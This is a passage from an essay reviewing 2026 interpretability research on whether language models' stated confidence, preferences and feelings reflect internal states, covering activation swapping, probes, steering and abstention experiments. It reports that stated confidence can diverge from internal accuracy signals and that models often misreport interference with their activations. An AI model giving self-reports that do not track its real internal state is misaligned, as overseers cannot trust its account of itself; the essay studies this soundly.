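- *Swapping.* They replaced the activations at the line break in a high-confidence trial with those from a low-confidence trial about a different question. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text hadn't changed. Swaps between trials with similar confidence didn't have this effect.
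- *Blocking.* They stopped the model from drawing on the line break when it stated its confidence, which changed up to 21% of its reports. Stopping it from drawing directly on the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

The state at the line break also reflects more than the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations explained 38%.

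The reports therefore satisfy the causal part of Comșa and Shanahan's definition. Their accuracy is harder to judge, because the researchers identified the state by its relation to the reports. An internal state that made the forecaster say "80%" would pass all three tests even if she always bet at 60%.

A model's other behaviour provides a partial check on its confidence reports. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma whether its answer was correct and then asked for a second answer. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The table compares two ways of predicting what Gemma did after a wrong answer, scored so that 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

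| Predictor | Whether Gemma rejects its wrong answer | Whether a changed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of measures, including stated confidence | 0.715 | 0.475 |
| Activations at the line break | 0.958 | 0.614 |

Gemma's activations contain information that affects its later judgement but is missing from its stated confidence. In the diagnosis experiments, a stated probability that left out such information failed Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency test. The activations are much less useful for predicting whether Gemma can correct a mistake, but the other measures can't predict this at all.

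Stated confidence may also be largely unrelated to whatever internal signal tracks accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. The two probes relied on almost perpendicular directions in activation space. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along a direction for stated confidence could move its average stated confidence on trivia questions from 48% down to 18% or up to 88%. When a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly opposed.

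The two signals can still rise and fall together from question to question, but because their directions are perpendicular, researchers can change one without directly changing the other. Miao and Ungar built a system that reads the accuracy signal and steers the stated confidence to match it, which made calibration four to seven times better. The reports then depended on an internal signal, but only because an outside program had connected the two.

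### Whether an internal signal guides choices

A credence should affect what an agent does as well as what it says. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. They measured a model's confidence in the first round by the probability it gave to its chosen option (adjusted for calibration) and by the confidence it stated when asked. Each measure helped to predict which questions the model would abstain on in the second round, even after accounting for the other measure. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its adjusted probability was 77%.

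They then steered Gemma 3 27B while it chose whether to answer or abstain. It abstained on 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. In their statistical analysis, a shift in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how Gemma's confidence affected its choice accounted for 26%.

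I think this shows that some internal state controls whether Gemma abstains, but it is weaker evidence that the state is confidence. To construct the steering vector, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues compared trials by the gap between the probability of Gemma's best answer and the probability of the abstain option. That gap depends on how readily Gemma guesses as well as on how confident it is in its answer. They also measured shifts in confidence by the change in this gap. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever the gap was negative, and the supposed cause is therefore nearly the same thing as the choice. Lowering the confidence Gemma needs before it answers could have produced the same results.

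In another test, the models were told to abstain whenever their confidence was below a certain threshold. They abstained more often as the threshold rose, but the switch to abstaining didn't happen where the threshold matched their measured confidence. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Across the four models, a one-point increase in confidence offset a threshold increase of 0.66 to 1.8 points. Either the measured confidence was on a different scale from whatever the models compared with the threshold, or the models weren't following the rule they were given.

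### Whether models notice changes to their own activations

Steering can change a model's stated confidence without the model detecting the interference. Other experiments test whether models can detect such interference, and Singh and colleagues re-examined several that seemed to show they can.

In one experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, a model had learned in training that the capital of France is Paris and was then given a text that said it was Rome. The researchers measured the strength of each belief from the model's activations, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the levels from examples. Gemma 3 27B predicted the level for the trained belief with 48% accuracy. Singh and colleagues got 57% from a classifier given only representations of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", from before the network had processed them. Gemma may therefore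 also have relied on the names rather than on its own beliefs.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had added a concept to their activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could do something similar when they only had to say whether someone had interfered. Singh and colleagues then added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. The models often reported these prompts as interference with their activations, and they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart even when they had a separate answer for each. They might have been detecting only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original experiment isn't good evidence that the models can introspect, though they don't rule out that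 the models can.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had changed. Ferrara compared their answers after real interventions with those after sham interventions that changed nothing. Other controls included random disturbances and a copy of the model that saw only the visible text.

No model showed an ability to tell real interventions from shams. The most precise result comes from 11,216 pairs of trials on two of the models, whose answers scored 0.5007 (chance is 0.5). The set that covered all eight models had only 508 usable pairs, too few to rule out a small ability in every one of them. But the method could detect the ability where it existed. After Ferrara trained a version of Qwen 2.5 7B to report such changes, it correctly identified all 100 interventions and all 100 shams. Even without that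 training, a probe could detect the interventions from Qwen's activations with 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contained information that Qwen's answers didn't reflect.

The models also stated how confident they were in these answers. Their confidence was informative in only two of the eight models, and Ferrara considers the result established in only one. Qwen 2.5 7B always said that nothing had changed, but its average confidence was 62% after a real intervention and 86% after a sham. The effect in GLM-4-9B was weaker, and Ferrara calls it suggestive, partly because these two effects were the largest of eight estimates and the analysis did not correct for selecting them.

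Qwen's lower confidence doesn't show that it detected the intervention, which may simply have disturbed the process that produces the number. A fever might similarly make the forecaster hesitant without her realising she was ill.

### Reports of preferences and feelings

The most direct comparison of the computations behind choices and reports is about preferences. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a report faithful if it matches behaviour and grounded if it comes from the process it describes. They count a report as introspective only if it is both.

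Qwen3 32B was trained to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated weights for five product features. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and very little about its price. In separate conversations, the model was asked to state each character's weights. Early in training, the weights that best explained its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the generated weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it stated. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had been trained only on examples of choices and not on describing the weights.

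Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their preferences. For each model, they estimated how much each trained component contributed to its choices and to its reports, and measured how similar the two patterns were. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. This is evidence that accurate reports and choices share some of their causes. But the team built all the accurate models on the later version of Qwen and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the extra training might explain part of the difference.

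Another experiment supports the idea that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is stored where the reporting process can use it. Qwen3 14B couldn't describe its preferences accurately when Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 of its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Researchers could test confidence in a similar way by checking whether the components that produce a stated confidence of 80% also produce the model's bets.

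*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides more evidence of privileged self-knowledge, though again not about confidence. A model's explanations of its own behaviour helped predict that behaviour better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones.

The evidence is weaker for reports of feelings. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were during conversations, and used probes to measure the same states before and after each rating question. Even where a probe and a rating were clearly related, probe readings taken before the question explained on average only 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for readings taken afterwards. Asking the question moved the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking about the length of the previous response.

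Steering a model towards happiness usually raised its happiness rating. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three probes in only 9 of 32 cases, so a report can be causally linked to a state without being a good measure of it. Stated confidence may be less vulnerable to the effect of the question, because Gemma's activations at the line break come before any request, but it might also track other states. Researchers could test this by steering a model towards happiness and checking whether its stated confidence also rises.

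### Whether any of these signals is a credence

Realists about credence could hope to find a signal that combines with a model's goals to guide many kinds of choice. The signals found so far do only part of this. The state at the line break affects what Gemma says about its confidence and whether it rejects its own answers, but the experiments didn't test it with bets. Miao and Ungar's accuracy signal predicts how often a model is right, but they didn't show that it guides the model's choices. It is more like the actual 65% frequency of rain in the forecaster's case than the 60% at which she bets. The signal that controls abstention does guide choices, but it may be partly a willingness to guess.

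Bets for and against an answer could help separate confidence from willingness to guess. Suppose a model would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if its answer is right, and 40 cents for one that pays $1 if it is wrong. If steering raises its credence in the answer to 0.8, the prices should change to 80 and 20 cents. If steering only makes it more willing to take risks, both prices should rise. A change to 80 and 20 cents still wouldn't be conclusive, because steering might instead have made money worth more to the model when its answer is right.

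There may also be no single signal of confidence. In the abstention experiments, the models' output probabilities and stated confidence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict the models' choices. Gemma's activations just before it answered contained information about both. If choices depend on several signals, a model's credence might be a property of their combined effect. This would fit Smolin and Wilder's finding that one number per case can predict many of a model's answers. Constructivists wouldn't need any part of the network to contain that number.

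The signals in the confidence experiments also concern only one kind of proposition, namely that the model's answer to a question is correct. A credence function covers many propositions, so if a signal represents credences, its values for related propositions should be at least roughly coherent on some fixed scale. Researchers could check for this coherence without asking the model how confident it is.
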